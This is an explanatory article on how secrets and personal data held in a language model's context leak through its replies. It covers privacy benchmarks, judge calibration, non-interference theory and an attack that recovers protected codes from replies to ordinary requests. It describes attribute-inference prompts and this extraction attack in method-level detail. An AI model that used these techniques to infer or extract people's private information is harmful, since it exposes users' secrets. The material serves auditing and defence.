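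The labels leave out the hardest decisions, which a working filter would still have to make. On average, about 56 of a user's 147 facts have no label for a given task, mostly because the three roles disagreed or GPT-5 was unsure. The labels also come from a model, which Mireshghallah and colleagues defend by citing earlier findings that models' judgments of what is private often match people's or are more cautious.

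The benchmark's judge also counts a fact as revealed only if the message explicitly states its entire value, and it is instructed to ignore anything implied. This makes its verdicts more consistent, but the chatbot's reply about the physiotherapist would pass if the fact were "Dana Reid has kidney dialysis". Even judges that look for implications can miss a lot, since a trained decoder outperformed one such judge on CIMemories tasks.

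### Inference from clues

A text without names can still identify someone by their job, town and a few dates, and language models can find such clues in ordinary writing. Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that models could infer personal information from the comments of 520 real Reddit users, according to *SPARC* (2026), which extends this research to transcribed speech. The 2024 study covered eight attributes, and the models did not have to rely on memorised training data.

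The method needs no special training. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reproduces a prompt adapted from that study. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert investigator, gives it one author's comments, and asks for step-by-step reasoning followed by its three best guesses. A defender can use a similar prompt on an assistant's replies to see what they reveal.

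Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, tested whether assistants that answer messages on a user's behalf imply secrets about that user. They gave each assistant 27 ordinary statements about an invented user and three records that suggested a sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy or financial distress. The assistant then answered routine messages about travel, meals or scheduling. A second language model played the recipient and guessed the sensitive attribute from only the incoming message and the reply.

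Huang and colleagues counted a reply as a direct leak if it contained the attribute's name or a synonym. To measure inferential leakage, they counted how often the attribute was among the recipient's top three guesses, then subtracted how often it was among them when the assistant had not seen the three records. If the recipient had diabetes among its top three guesses in 30% of cases with the records and 5% without them, the leakage would be 25 percentage points. They scored leakage only on tasks that the assistant could complete without the sensitive records.

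The table shows the results when the assistants had instructions to protect the user's privacy. A leak in any of five replies counted.

| Model | Direct leakage | Inferential leakage | Replies meeting all task requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% | 94.8% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% | 90.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% | 96.2% |
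| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% | 94.8% |

A filter that searched for the names of medical conditions would have blocked nothing in the replies from GPT-6.1-Sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash. The replies still gave clues, such as a request for low-sodium food, which suggests high blood pressure, or for a mini-fridge to store medication, which suggests diabetes. An assistant could reveal less by asking whether the room has a fridge.

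The privacy instructions reduced GPT-6.1-Sol's inferential leakage from 40.8% to 25.2% and barely affected how well it met the task requirements. In CIMemories, by contrast, stricter instructions made GPT-5 leave out necessary facts as well as private ones. The results may differ because InferPriv's protected tasks didn't need the sensitive records, so the assistant could ignore them without doing the tasks any worse.

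These rates don't apply to every secret. Huang and colleagues chose attributes that affect what people eat, buy or ask for, and an account number would leave fewer such clues. But their simulated recipient knew nothing about the user beforehand. A colleague who already suspects a pregnancy might take a single request for a non-alcoholic drink as confirmation.

### The motivated intruder

Someone trying to identify the person in a text can also look things up. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, therefore uses a "motivated intruder" test. The test is whether a competent person with access to resources such as the internet and public records could work out who the text is about.

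*Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder* (Grötzner and Tippe, 2026) turns this test into instructions for a language model. Its gateway checks prompts before an organisation sends them to an outside model, but an output filter could use the same method. The gateway estimates how many real people fit a description. If the estimate is below five, it replaces details with plausible substitutes or more general terms, and deletes them only as a last resort. One prompt mentioned a master's degree from TU Berlin, a final grade of 1.2 and a particular scholarship, which together pointed to one person. The gateway changed the university to "a German technical university" and the grade to "a very good final grade".

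On 127 test prompts, the gateway removed 90% of the trade secrets that were recognisable only from context, while Presidio removed 3%. Presidio isn't designed to find trade secrets, so its low score reflects limited coverage more than faulty detection. The gateway did less well on 27 long, detailed stories, where it removed 82% of the personal data. The gateway also needs a capable model. Three models small enough for a consumer graphics card were no better than chance at detecting implied health data and similar information, so Grötzner and Tippe used Gemini 2.5 Pro instead.

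The threshold of five people is approximate, because the model estimates how many people fit a description without counting them. In one case, the prompt described a PhD student in Germany who worked on industrial cybersecurity and had a particular publication history. The human experts couldn't agree whether this description fitted one person or more than five.

The threshold also protects only a person's identity. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's table of 30 benefit recipients would pass a five-person rule, although it reveals their race. Grötzner and Tippe accept this kind of disclosure so that prompts remain useful. It isn't always acceptable in an output filter that protects a diagnosis, because the reader often knows who the message is about.

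The intruder in their test has no access to private records, but colleagues and relatives know many things that aren't on the internet. An operator can allow for this by listing what each type of reader probably knows and running the judge once with each list. For the clinic's chatbot, one list might be empty and another might include "Dana Reid has been ill since the autumn." The operator still has to decide which readers to plan for.

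### Checking the judge

To calibrate a judge, the operator has two people independently label a sample of real replies, including some that the judge passed. Comparing the judge's verdicts with those labels gives its true and false positive rates, which the operator can use to choose the confidence or severity score that triggers an alarm. The operator needs to repeat the comparison whenever the judge's model or prompt changes.

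A judge can also give different answers to the same question. Grötzner and Tippe ran their judge five times on each prompt and took the majority verdict. All five runs agreed about 95% of the time, and the first three would have given the same verdict in 99% of cases, so three runs are probably enough.

A judge's agreement with people is harder to interpret. Suleymanov and colleagues checked GPT-5's verdicts on 400 replies and found that people agreed with it about private information in at least 97% of cases. For unprotected replies, though, people agreed with it on all three of its categories at once only 77% of the time. When leaks are rare, a judge can also agree with people often by passing every reply.

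Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by giving 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Grötzner and Tippe report an alpha of 1.00 for whether a prompt contained any personal data, but 0.66 for personal data that was only implied and 0.50 for implied trade secrets. But alpha can be misleadingly low when almost no leaks are left to find. After the gateway had cleaned the prompts, the judge and the human expert disagreed about health data and similar information in only one of the 127 prompts, yet alpha was 0.00. It is better to report the number of disagreements alongside alpha.

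A disagreement doesn't always mean the judge is wrong. A second expert reviewed the 47 disagreements on the original prompts and attributed 42 of them to overlapping categories or a labelling slip. Of the other five, the judge was right about three. For example, it recognised that an unpublished thesis topic could be confidential, which the first expert had missed. However, it wrongly classified student ID numbers as trade secrets. The second expert reviewed only disagreements, so the review would have missed any mistake that the judge and the first expert shared.

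People are even less reliable when they have to predict what a model could infer. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults short comments from which a model could infer one of eight attributes, such as age or occupation. Participants rated how likely it was that a model could infer each attribute. They recognised the attribute a model could infer 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%.

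Even that small lead over chance is hard to interpret, because a participant who answered "very likely" every time would have scored 100%. Wang and colleagues also calculated a score that gives equal weight to ruling out the other seven attributes. The average was 0.58, and answering "very likely" every time would have scored 0.50.

Human labels are therefore a reasonable standard for what a text states but a poor one for what it implies. A better test for inference uses invented people with known attributes, as InferPriv does, and checks whether a judge who hasn't been told those attributes can guess them from the text.

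A judge's confidence needs the same kind of test. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six leading models, found that they misjudged authors' ages and that their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. It also cites an audit of eleven models that found large differences in accuracy by race and gender when the models attributed quotations from indirect evidence. An operator should therefore measure a judge's errors separately for different groups of users.

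### Editing and over-blocking

When a judge finds a leak, the filter can block the whole reply or try to edit it. People find this kind of editing difficult. In the survey, only 28% of participants' rewrites stopped the model from inferring the attribute, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's and at most 24% of those from Rescriber, a tool that detects and replaces personal information.

Many rewrites changed the wording but kept the clue. One comment described a ghost in Munich's Residenz palace. ChatGPT changed this to "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, so the model could still infer the city. A participant succeeded by writing about a "local ghost story spot" and changing the monarch to a man. In a sample of rewrites, simple paraphrases worked 37% of the time, while replacing details with more general ones worked 67% of the time. These percentages are useful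 mainly for comparing strategies, because the researchers tried to select equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful rewrites.

Suleymanov and colleagues tested an automatic editing loop in which one model criticises a draft and another rewrites it, for up to three rounds. They tried it with 13 models on questions designed to draw out sensitive claims, many of them about public figures. The claims included defamatory and dangerously false statements as well as private information, so the results don't apply directly to secrets in a context window.

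The share of replies with sensitive content fell from 78% to 51%, but most of the improvement came from a careful prompt for the first draft, which alone reduced the share to 55%. The editing loop helped GPT-5 more, lowering its share from 37% after the prompt to 28%. GPT-5's replies also became longer because it added context. Llama-3.3-70B removed text instead, and its average reply shrank from 1,479 characters to 394. Its usefulness score from another model fell from 6.1 out of 10 to 4.8.

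Removing a detail can also make the rest of a text useless. One user asked Grötzner and Tippe's gateway for help with an error code in a photo editor. The gateway replaced the editor's name with an invented one, so the outside model could not interpret the code. Overall, the gateway seriously damaged 18% of the answers, compared with 22% for Presidio. For prompts full of personal data and trade secrets, the figures were 28% for the gateway and 16% for Presidio.

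The gateway took an average of 14 seconds and cost about 1.9 cents per prompt, so checking a million outputs would cost about $19,000. Presidio took 0.03 seconds per prompt. Sending the judge only the replies that a pattern detector flags would be cheaper, but the detector would pass the replies that most need a judge. A better way to save money is to send the judge only the replies that the model wrote with a protected record in its context.

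## Why one acceptable output does not show that nothing leaked

Filters that use patterns, classifiers or judges assess a reply by its text. But whether a reply leaks also depends on how likely the model would have been to write it if the secret had been different, which the text alone doesn't show. A filter can therefore assess the text correctly and still pass a reply that helps a reader work out the secret.

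### Non-interference

Suppose a model has the code 37 in its context and a user asks it to recommend a film. If every possible recommendation would have been just as likely with any other code, the reply reveals nothing about the code. Computer scientists call this condition non-interference. Let P(output | s) be the probability of an output when the secret is s and everything else in the context stays the same. Non-interference then requires that

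P(output | s) = P(output | s′) for every output and all secrets s and s′.

The ratio of these two probabilities measures how much a reader can learn. Suppose the reader thinks 37 and 42 are equally likely to be the code, then receives a reply that the model is three times as likely to write when the code is 37 as when it is 42. The reader should now consider 37 three times as likely as 42. Under non-interference, every such ratio is 1, so collecting more outputs doesn't help the reader infer the code.

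A model can use the secret and still meet this condition. Suppose it adds the code to a fresh random number from 00 to 99 and reports the last two digits of the total. If the code is 37 and the random number is 80, it reports 17. A different code would have changed the result, but all 100 results are equally likely whatever the code is, so "17" reveals nothing about it. Perfect encryption works the same way, as Clarkson and Schneider (2009) explain in *Hyperproperties*. Any two messages must have the same probability of producing each encrypted text.

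An operator can relax the condition to allow for facts the reader is allowed to know. The clinic's patients are allowed to know when Dana Reid is away but not why, so the equation only has to hold between calendar entries with the same hours. If her entry said "jury service" instead of "dialysis", each reply should be exactly as likely as before. The sentence about her treatment at the hospital fails this test, because the model would almost never write it about someone on jury service.

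### A list with one number missing

Suppose a user asks for random two-digit numbers, and the model chooses each one uniformly and independently from the 99 values other than the code, 37. Every list passes an exact-match filter because 37 never appears, and a linguistic judge would find only random numbers.

A reader who knows about this habit can cross off each number that appears. After n numbers, each value other than the code has a (98/99)ⁿ chance of not having appeared, so on average 99 × (98/99)ⁿ of these values remain, along with the code. If all codes were equally likely at the start, each remaining value is equally likely to be the code, and the reader can do no better than pick one of them.

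| Numbers listed | Other values still missing, on average | Reader's chance of guessing the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1% |
| 100 | 36 | 2.7% |
| 300 | 4.7 | 20% |
| 500 | 0.6 | 74% |

Five lists of 100 numbers from separate conversations are as useful for working out the code as one list of 500, although any one of the five alone gives the reader less than a 3% chance of guessing it.

Nobody could discover the habit by studying one short list. A model with no secret, choosing at random from all 100 values, would omit the number 37 from a list of 100 numbers about 37% of the time. Even in a list of 500, it would omit at least one value nearly half the time. A missing number is evidence only to a reader who knows how the model chooses its numbers.

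Real models don't choose numbers uniformly, and they may avoid a protected value only some of the time. Fairoze and colleagues call this avoidance "suppression" and have measured it in deployed models. The arithmetic above applies to the extreme case, in which the model never writes the code.

### Why a rule for single replies can't be equivalent

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined non-interference in 1982 for computers whose users had different security clearances. A system met the definition if deleting all the commands from users with high clearance left the outputs seen by users with low clearance unchanged. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, describes it as a foundation for military security policies. The 1982 definition covered deterministic systems, in which the same commands always produce the same outputs. Later researchers extended it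 to systems that involve chance, and that version applies to language models.

"The reply must not contain 37" is a rule for single runs, because a filter can check each reply without reference to any other. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, showed that a whole family of confidentiality rules related to non-interference can't take this form. Here is a version of the argument:

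1. If a rule applies to runs one at a time, removing some runs from a system can never break it, because every remaining run was already acceptable.
2. Take a system that is equally likely to produce any output, whatever the secret is. Its outputs reveal nothing.
3. Remove every run except those in which the output is the secret.
4. Every remaining run was acceptable before, but the system now always discloses the secret. The rule "outputs reveal nothing about the secret" therefore can't apply to runs one at a time.

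*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyzes mechanisms, such as firewalls, that monitor a program as it runs and stop it when it is about to break a rule. An output filter that checks each reply separately works in much the same way. Such a mechanism can only test each run individually, so it can't precisely enforce the rule that no information about the secret reaches the reader. In Schneider's analysis, replacing a forbidden step with a permitted one makes no material difference, so a filter that edits replies has the same limitation.

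Schneider's result doesn't cover mechanisms with information about what else the program might have done. A filter able to rerun the model could get some of that information by doing so.

Clarkson and Schneider later called rules of this kind hyperproperties. A hyperproperty permits or forbids whole systems, rather than individual runs as an ordinary property does. For example, if response times may average at most one second, whether a three-second response is acceptable depends on how long all the others took. Similarly, whether a list without 37 is acceptable depends on the lists that the model would have written with other codes. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) explains that monitoring software therefore can't analyse runs in isolation, because a violation generally involves several of them.

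Some rules of this type are weaker than non-interference because they require only that an innocent explanation be possible. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) gives the example of initial-state opacity, which requires every run to look the same to outsiders as some run that started without a secret. The random-number model passes, since a model with no secret could produce any of the same lists by chance. But such a model would produce a list of 500 numbers with no 37 in it only about 0.7% of the time, so the innocent explanation is possible but unlikely.

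An example from Clarkson and Schneider also shows the difference between possibility and probability. A system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit (0 or 1). Both outputs are possible whatever the bit is, but if the system picks each of the three options a third of the time, its output equals the secret bit two-thirds of the time. An operator who wants to protect the bit therefore needs the version of non-interference that takes probabilities into account.

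### How a filter can create a leak

Now suppose the model has no information about the code and chooses from all 100 values, so its lists satisfy non-interference. The operator adds a filter that silently replaces each 37 with another random draw, repeating the draw until it gets a different number.

The delivered numbers are now uniform over the other 99 values, as they were when the model avoided the code. The table above still applies, so after 500 numbers a reader can guess the code about 74% of the time, and this leak comes entirely from the filter. McLean warned in a footnote that eliminating possible outputs can open an information channel that didn't exist before.

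The operator's logs would make the filter look successful, because about 63% of lists of 100 numbers would contain 37 by chance, and the filter would record each correction as a prevented leak. But delivering the lists unchanged would have revealed nothing, even though most of them contained the code.

An operator can't solve this by telling the filter to ignore 37, because the model might write it in answer to "What is the code?" That reply would disclose the secret, even though the same number in a random list reveals nothing. The filter would have to distinguish the two cases by how the model produced the number, which the reply doesn't show.

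Discarding the whole list and starting again has a similar effect. Suppose the filter makes one fresh list of 100 whenever the original contains 37, then delivers the new list whatever it contains. The code would appear in about 40% of the delivered lists, while any other value would appear in about 64%. A reader would need more lists to find the code, but could still identify it as the number that appears too rarely. Stopping the reply doesn't necessarily help either. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022) points out that an attacker could learn something just from the fact that the program stopped.

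### Enforcing a stricter rule

Although Schneider's result means that a filter can't enforce non-interference exactly, a filter can enforce a stricter rule that guarantees it. For example, the rule could require the clinic's chatbot to answer every question with "Please phone the clinic". The probability of that reply is then 1 whatever the calendar contains, and the filter only has to replace any reply that differs from it.

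Schneider acknowledges this option in a footnote, noting that monitors said to prevent information flow instead enforce a stricter policy that rules it out. He also warns that such a policy may forbid harmless runs. In the extreme case, it permits no runs. The fixed reply is nearly as bad, because patients would have no reason to use the chatbot.

Some strict rules have much smaller drawbacks. An operator could send all requests for random numbers to an ordinary random-number generator that has no access to the code. Users would get better random numbers, and the lists would reveal nothing about the code. But the decision to use the generator must depend only on the user's request. If that decision depended on whether the model's list contained 37, the lists users received would show the same shortage of 37s as under the filter that discards lists.

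The same approach can work for whole replies. *Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* (2021) describes secure multi-execution, which runs a program several times at different security levels. Runs at a low level receive a default value in place of secret data. Similarly, a language model can write its reply to an outsider from a context with the secret removed. The reply then cannot depend on the secret, provided nothing else in the context does.

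This works for a film recommendation but not for a task that needs the secret, such as arranging a meeting around a hospital appointment. Exact non-interference is the wrong goal for such a task. The operator can instead require non-interference only for the details that the recipient shouldn't learn, or let the output depend somewhat on the secret and try to limit that dependence, for example by adding random noise to published figures.

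Fairoze and colleagues conclude that a defence against leaks from the context would have to make the model's output distribution approximately the same for every value of the secret. They see this mainly as a problem for training rather than filtering. They don't know how to do it for free-text secrets, because nobody can list all the other possible secrets that the outputs would have to fit equally well.

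### Rerunning the model with another secret

Another possible answer to Schneider is to give the filter the missing information. An operator controls the model and the secret, so it could replace 37 with 42 in the context, run the same prompt again and compare the outputs.

Comparing runs with different secrets is an established way to test deterministic programs for leaks. Clarkson and Schneider describe self-composition, in which a program runs alongside a copy of itself with the same public inputs but different secrets. The public outputs of the two must match, and a single mismatch proves that the secret affected the output.

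Two replies from a language model will usually differ even if the secret has no effect, because the model chooses its words partly at random. The operator could use the same random numbers in both runs, if the system allows it, but the test would then be too strict. The model that adds the code to a random number would fail because its output changes with the code, even though a reader learns nothing from that output. Matching replies don't prove much either, because the next pair of replies might differ.

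If the reply about the physiotherapist stops mentioning a hospital when the calendar entry changes to jury service, an operator still has good reason to investigate. But to find out whether the difference is systematic, the operator has to compare many replies written with one secret to many written with another, which tests the model's distributions rather than the safety of a particular reply.

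The number of replies needed to detect a leak depends on how strongly the code affects them. Suppose we rerun the model with other codes and find that 37 normally makes up 1% of its random numbers. If the code is 37 and the model never writes it, the leak is easy to detect, because if the code had no effect, the chance of getting 500 numbers without a 37 would be only about 0.7%.

Now suppose the model writes the code half as often as usual. In 2,000 numbers, the auditor should expect 37 to appear about 10 times instead of 20. If the auditor raises an alarm at 12 appearances or fewer, the test detects this change 79% of the time and gives a false alarm about 4% of the time when the model writes the code at its usual rate. With only 100 numbers, the expected counts would be 0.5 and 1, which are too close to distinguish reliably.

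This calculation also works only if the auditor knows what to count. A secret could affect an ordinary email's length, tone or choice of examples. A statistical model can learn which features matter, but only from many replies. Fairoze and colleagues collected ten replies to each prompt for each of 1,000 sampled secrets. For the models that leaked most, their decoder of two-digit codes stopped improving after training on about 200 to 400 of those samples. An operator can run this test before release, but couldn't repeat it for every reply before delivery.

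Even a thorough comparison covers only the prompts and secrets in the test. A model that shows no leak when asked for films may leak when asked for random numbers. If the test finds no difference, there may still be an effect that was too small to detect with that sample or that the decoder could not pick up.

### What the impossibility results prove

A list of random numbers doesn't contain the information a filter would need to judge it, so a faster computer wouldn't help. Two papers prove limits of another kind, for filters that may have all the relevant text but can't reliably work out whether it is acceptable.

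*LLM Censorship* (2023) distinguishes rules about an output's form from rules about its meaning. Its main argument, which relies on models' ability to follow instructions, shows that whether an output has a forbidden meaning can be undecidable, meaning that no program could give the right answer in every case, however long it ran. The result does not show how often a filter would fail in practice.

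*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) considers filters that could give the right answer in principle but would take too long. It assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that no computer can solve certain problems in a practical amount of time. Under these assumptions, filtering a model's prompts or outputs for harmful content can also take too long. The paper concludes that filters separate from the model can't be enough to make it safe.

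Both results rule out a general guarantee, so they matter most when someone is deliberately trying to get forbidden content past the filter. Filters can still be useful, since neither result implies that an ordinary leak, such as a customer's card number in a summary, will be hard to find.

An operator can also avoid these problems with rules such as allowing only twenty approved replies. Rules about meaning still need a judge that will sometimes be wrong. *LLM Censorship* concludes that operators should treat this as a computer security problem and adapt established security methods, instead of relying on better models to detect forbidden text. The simplest such method is to keep a secret out of the model's context when the task doesn't need it.

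## Testing harmless-looking outputs for a secret in the context

An operator can use a test developed by Fairoze and colleagues to check whether a model's replies reveal a secret in its context. They present it as an attack in which an outsider tries to infer someone else's secret. An auditor can run the same attack on invented secrets and count the correct guesses.

### The predicate inference game

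A predicate is a yes-or-no question about the context, such as whether it contains a memory about a pregnancy. In the predicate inference game, a challenger gives the model a context drawn at random, and a guesser sends the model a fixed number of requests from a permitted set. The guesser then reads the replies, answers the question, and wins if the answer is right. The permitted set can range from a single request for a story to every request that doesn't ask for the secret.

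The guesser sees only the text of the replies, as any customer would. Before the game, it can practise on the same public model with secrets it chooses, and so learn how each secret changes the replies.

Suppose these practice runs show that an assistant asks for an aisle seat in 30% of its travel emails when its memory includes a back injury, and in 10% when it doesn't. An email with that request triples the odds that the user has a back injury. An email without it multiplies the odds by 70/90, or about 0.78. After two emails with the request and one without, the odds have risen by a factor of 3 × 3 × 0.78, or about 7.

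The best possible guesser would compute this sum from the exact probability of each whole reply. Nobody can calculate those probabilities from text alone, so Fairoze and colleagues train a decoder to estimate the answer from examples.

### Running the test

For a numeric code, the decoder guesses the digit in each position instead of answering yes or no. An auditor would proceed as follows:

1. Write a system prompt that tells the model to keep a code private, and insert a random code. Fairoze and colleagues drew 1,000 codes for each model and code length.
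2. Send ordinary requests and keep the replies. The researchers used 18 templates, including requests for random numbers, a recipe and a trivia quiz, and collected ten replies for each code and request.
3. Set aside a tenth of the codes, with all their replies, for the final test, and another tenth for tuning the decoder.
4. Train the decoder on the rest. Most of their decoders were versions of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model, trained to read a reply and assign a probability to each possible digit.
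5. Score the decoder on the codes set aside for the final test.
6. Shuffle the codes so that they no longer match the replies, then train and score an identical decoder on the shuffled data.

The last step is to train decoders on shuffled codes as a control. If a decoder still beats chance, its score must come from something other than the secret, such as a programming error that exposes the answers. In the numeric tests, these decoders had an advantage of at most 0.02.

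A chance score on the shuffled codes doesn't rule out every mistake. Suppose the auditor collects the replies for low codes on Monday and for high codes on Tuesday, and the provider updates the model overnight. A decoder could learn to tell the two model versions apart, and so score well on the real codes but at chance on the shuffled ones. Collecting the replies in random order avoids this problem.

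The auditor should also ask for the code directly, because recovering it with a decoder shows little if the model reveals it when asked. Of the eight models that refused all 160 direct requests, some denied having a code, while others said they had confidential instructions and declined to repeat them.

### Channel entropy

Accuracy measures only how often the decoder's first choice is correct. Channel entropy also reflects the decoder's confidence, because it measures how much uncertainty about the code remains after the decoder reads the replies.

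Suppose the code is 37, and the decoder gives a probability of 1/2 to a 3 in the first position and 1/4 to a 7 in the second. The first digit scores −log₂(1/2), or 1 bit, and the second scores −log₂(1/4), or 2 bits, for a total of 3 bits. The channel entropy is the average of this total over all the test codes, and lower values mean more leakage. A decoder that is always certain and right scores zero, while one that spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits scores 3.32 bits per digit, or 6.64 for a two-digit code.

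A decoder can score above 6.64 bits if it gives high probability to wrong digits. If it had given the 7 a probability of only one in a thousand, that digit alone would have added about 10 bits to the score. A score above 6.64 means the decoder did worse than a uniform guess, and isn't evidence that the model kept the secret.

### Results for numeric codes

Fairoze and colleagues collected replies from the eight models in April 2026. The table shows their best results on two-digit codes for five of the models. For each measure, they chose the request and decoder that revealed the most, so the two figures in each row may come from different decoders.

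| Model | Digits guessed correctly | Channel entropy (no leakage = 6.64 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5% | 3.09 |
| Grok 4 | 94.5% | 5.21 |

High accuracy doesn't require high confidence. The 2.06 bits for Opus is about one bit per digit, so the right digit has a probability of roughly a half, which is enough to make it the first choice.

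For four-digit codes, which a blind guess would get right once in 10,000 times, the best decoder recovered the whole code in 82% of cases for Opus and 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Opus result came from an adaptive method, which chooses each new request based on the digits it has already guessed. Fixed requests recovered the code from Opus in 44% of cases, so an audit that used only fixed requests would have understated the recovery rate by almost half. On Gemini, the adaptive method did worse than fixed requests, at 23%, so an auditor should try both.

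Longer codes leaked mainly through their first digits. For eight-digit codes, the best decoder for Gemini 3.1 Pro always got the first digit right, but its best average over all eight positions was 41%.

The two remaining models with published two-digit figures, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, had channel entropies of 6.52 and 6.62 bits, close to no leakage. Fairoze and colleagues report that neither exceeded chance at four digits or more. For Grok 4.1 Fast, this is hard to reconcile with another of their results, in which every one of the eight models except GPT-5.4 nano exceeded 30% accuracy on the first digit of an eight-digit code. Grok 4.1 Fast may be at chance for the whole code but still leak the first digit.

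GPT-5.4 nano's own best result on that first digit was 19%, against 10% for guessing, and this could be luck. A decoder that guesses has about a 0.5% chance of getting at least 19 of 100 digits right. If the auditor tries 100 independent combinations of request and decoder and reports the best, the chance that at least one scores that high by guessing is about 37%. The auditor should therefore choose the combination on the tuning data and report its score on the final test data.

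Requests for many numbers of the same length as the code leaked by far the most. Open-ended requests, such as for a recipe, and two-turn conversations leaked almost nothing when the code had two digits. A second experiment suggests that a chatbot may still leak a secret even if it never writes lists of random numbers.

### Real requests with the digits removed

Fairoze and colleagues gave six models a one-digit code to protect and had them answer 178 real user requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One decoder counted how often each digit appeared in the replies. Three others used the replies' length, writing style and sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), respectively. The researchers ran these three again after deleting every digit from the replies.

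The table shows how often each decoder identified the code in 80 test cases. Guessing would give 10%, and scores of 17.5% or more are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Digit counts | Length, digits deleted | Style, digits deleted | Embeddings, digits deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.8% | 71.3% | 32.5% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0% | 57.5% | 36.3% | 12.5% |
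| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.3% | 51.3% | 32.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.8% | 41.3% | 11.3% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 11.3% | 26.3% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Every model leaked information about the code through at least one feature unrelated to the digits in its replies. For Opus, counting digits revealed almost nothing, but a decoder given embeddings of the same replies with the digits removed identified the code 61% of the time. An output filter that removed all numbers would therefore have left most of this leakage. The researchers also trained these decoders on shuffled codes, and none of the 42 scores was significant.

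These figures don't directly contradict the near-zero leakage from open-ended templates, because a one-digit code has ten possible values instead of 100 and the decoders were different. But the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. It also has few test cases, and the decoders had seen all ten possible codes in training.

### User memories

Because most of the information an assistant has about its user is not numerical, Fairoze and colleagues ran the game with personal memories from CIMemories, the benchmark of messages that assistants write for invented users. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections from 15 of one user's memories, had it write the benchmark's messages, and trained a decoder based on Llama-3.2-3B to predict whether each memory had been in the context.

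On these messages, the decoder's advantage was 0.319 and the linguistic judge's was 0.058. The judge's task was to look for explicit repetition of a memory, so the gap doesn't show how well a judge would do if it were told to look for clues.

One message explained a change in the user's productivity at work. It mentioned four days of leave for court appearances, and both the judge and the decoder detected the memory behind that detail. Only the decoder detected a second memory, that the user had read two books about adoption, which the message never discussed. This detection is weak evidence, because the decoder also flags nearly a third of messages written without the memory in question.

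The decoder infers whether a memory was present, but not its contents. Detecting a memory about a pregnancy reveals the pregnancy, but detecting a memory of the user's salary doesn't reveal the amount. Fairoze and colleagues argue that presence is the right thing to test for contextual integrity, because a memory that shaped the message despite being irrelevant to the task has already gone where it shouldn't. They didn't test whether a series of yes-or-no questions could recover a memory's contents, and they used only one user's profile.

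### Suppression

The researchers' explanation for the leaked codes is that the models avoid writing them. They measure this suppression as

suppression = 1 − (how often the model writes the protected value ÷ how often chance would produce it).

By chance, a two-digit code would make up 1% of the two-digit numbers a model writes. If the protected code makes up 0.37% of them, it appears at 0.37 times the chance rate, so suppression is 1 − 0.37, or 0.63, the score for Claude Opus 4.6. A score of 1 means the model never writes the code, as in the earlier example of a list with one number missing.

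Models produce some numbers more often than others even when there is no secret in the context. *FLIPS* (2026), which uses random-number sequences to identify models, cites a study of six models that each had their own biases. A model might write 42 often and 90 almost never, so the suppression score for any single code can mislead. The average over all 100 codes avoids this problem because their frequencies add up to 100% and so always average 1%. An auditor still has to train a decoder on the particular model, because biases differ between models.

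If suppression causes the leak, a decoder should recover the protected number but not other numbers in the context. To test this, Fairoze and colleagues put several numbers of the same length in the context and told the model to protect one. When the context contained an explicitly labelled two-digit code and three other numbers, the decoder recovered the protected code from Opus 38% of the time and the other numbers 0.7% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. Opus wrote the protected code two to eleven times less often than the others, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never wrote it.

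Models that suppress more should also leak more. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between suppression and leakage was 0.95 (1 would mean identical rankings). Most of this correlation comes from the gap between models that leak a lot and models that hardly leak. Among the three models the researchers class as leaky in this analysis, the correlation was only 0.50, which means little with so few models. GPT-5.4 suppressed its code more than Opus did (0.69 against 0.63) but leaked less.

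The strongest evidence comes from tests that changed the instruction but kept the same model. The researchers trained each decoder on replies written under a default instruction, then tested it on replies to other instructions. The table shows the share of digits each decoder predicted correctly in two-digit codes, where chance is 0.10.

| Model | Long formal policy | Default instruction | "Keep it private" | Entry in a memory file |
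|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

For Opus, accuracy rose from 0.054 under the one-line instruction to 0.643 under a long policy that forbade it to output, paraphrase or encode the "protected value". Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided the code almost completely under every wording, so the wording had little effect on its leakage.

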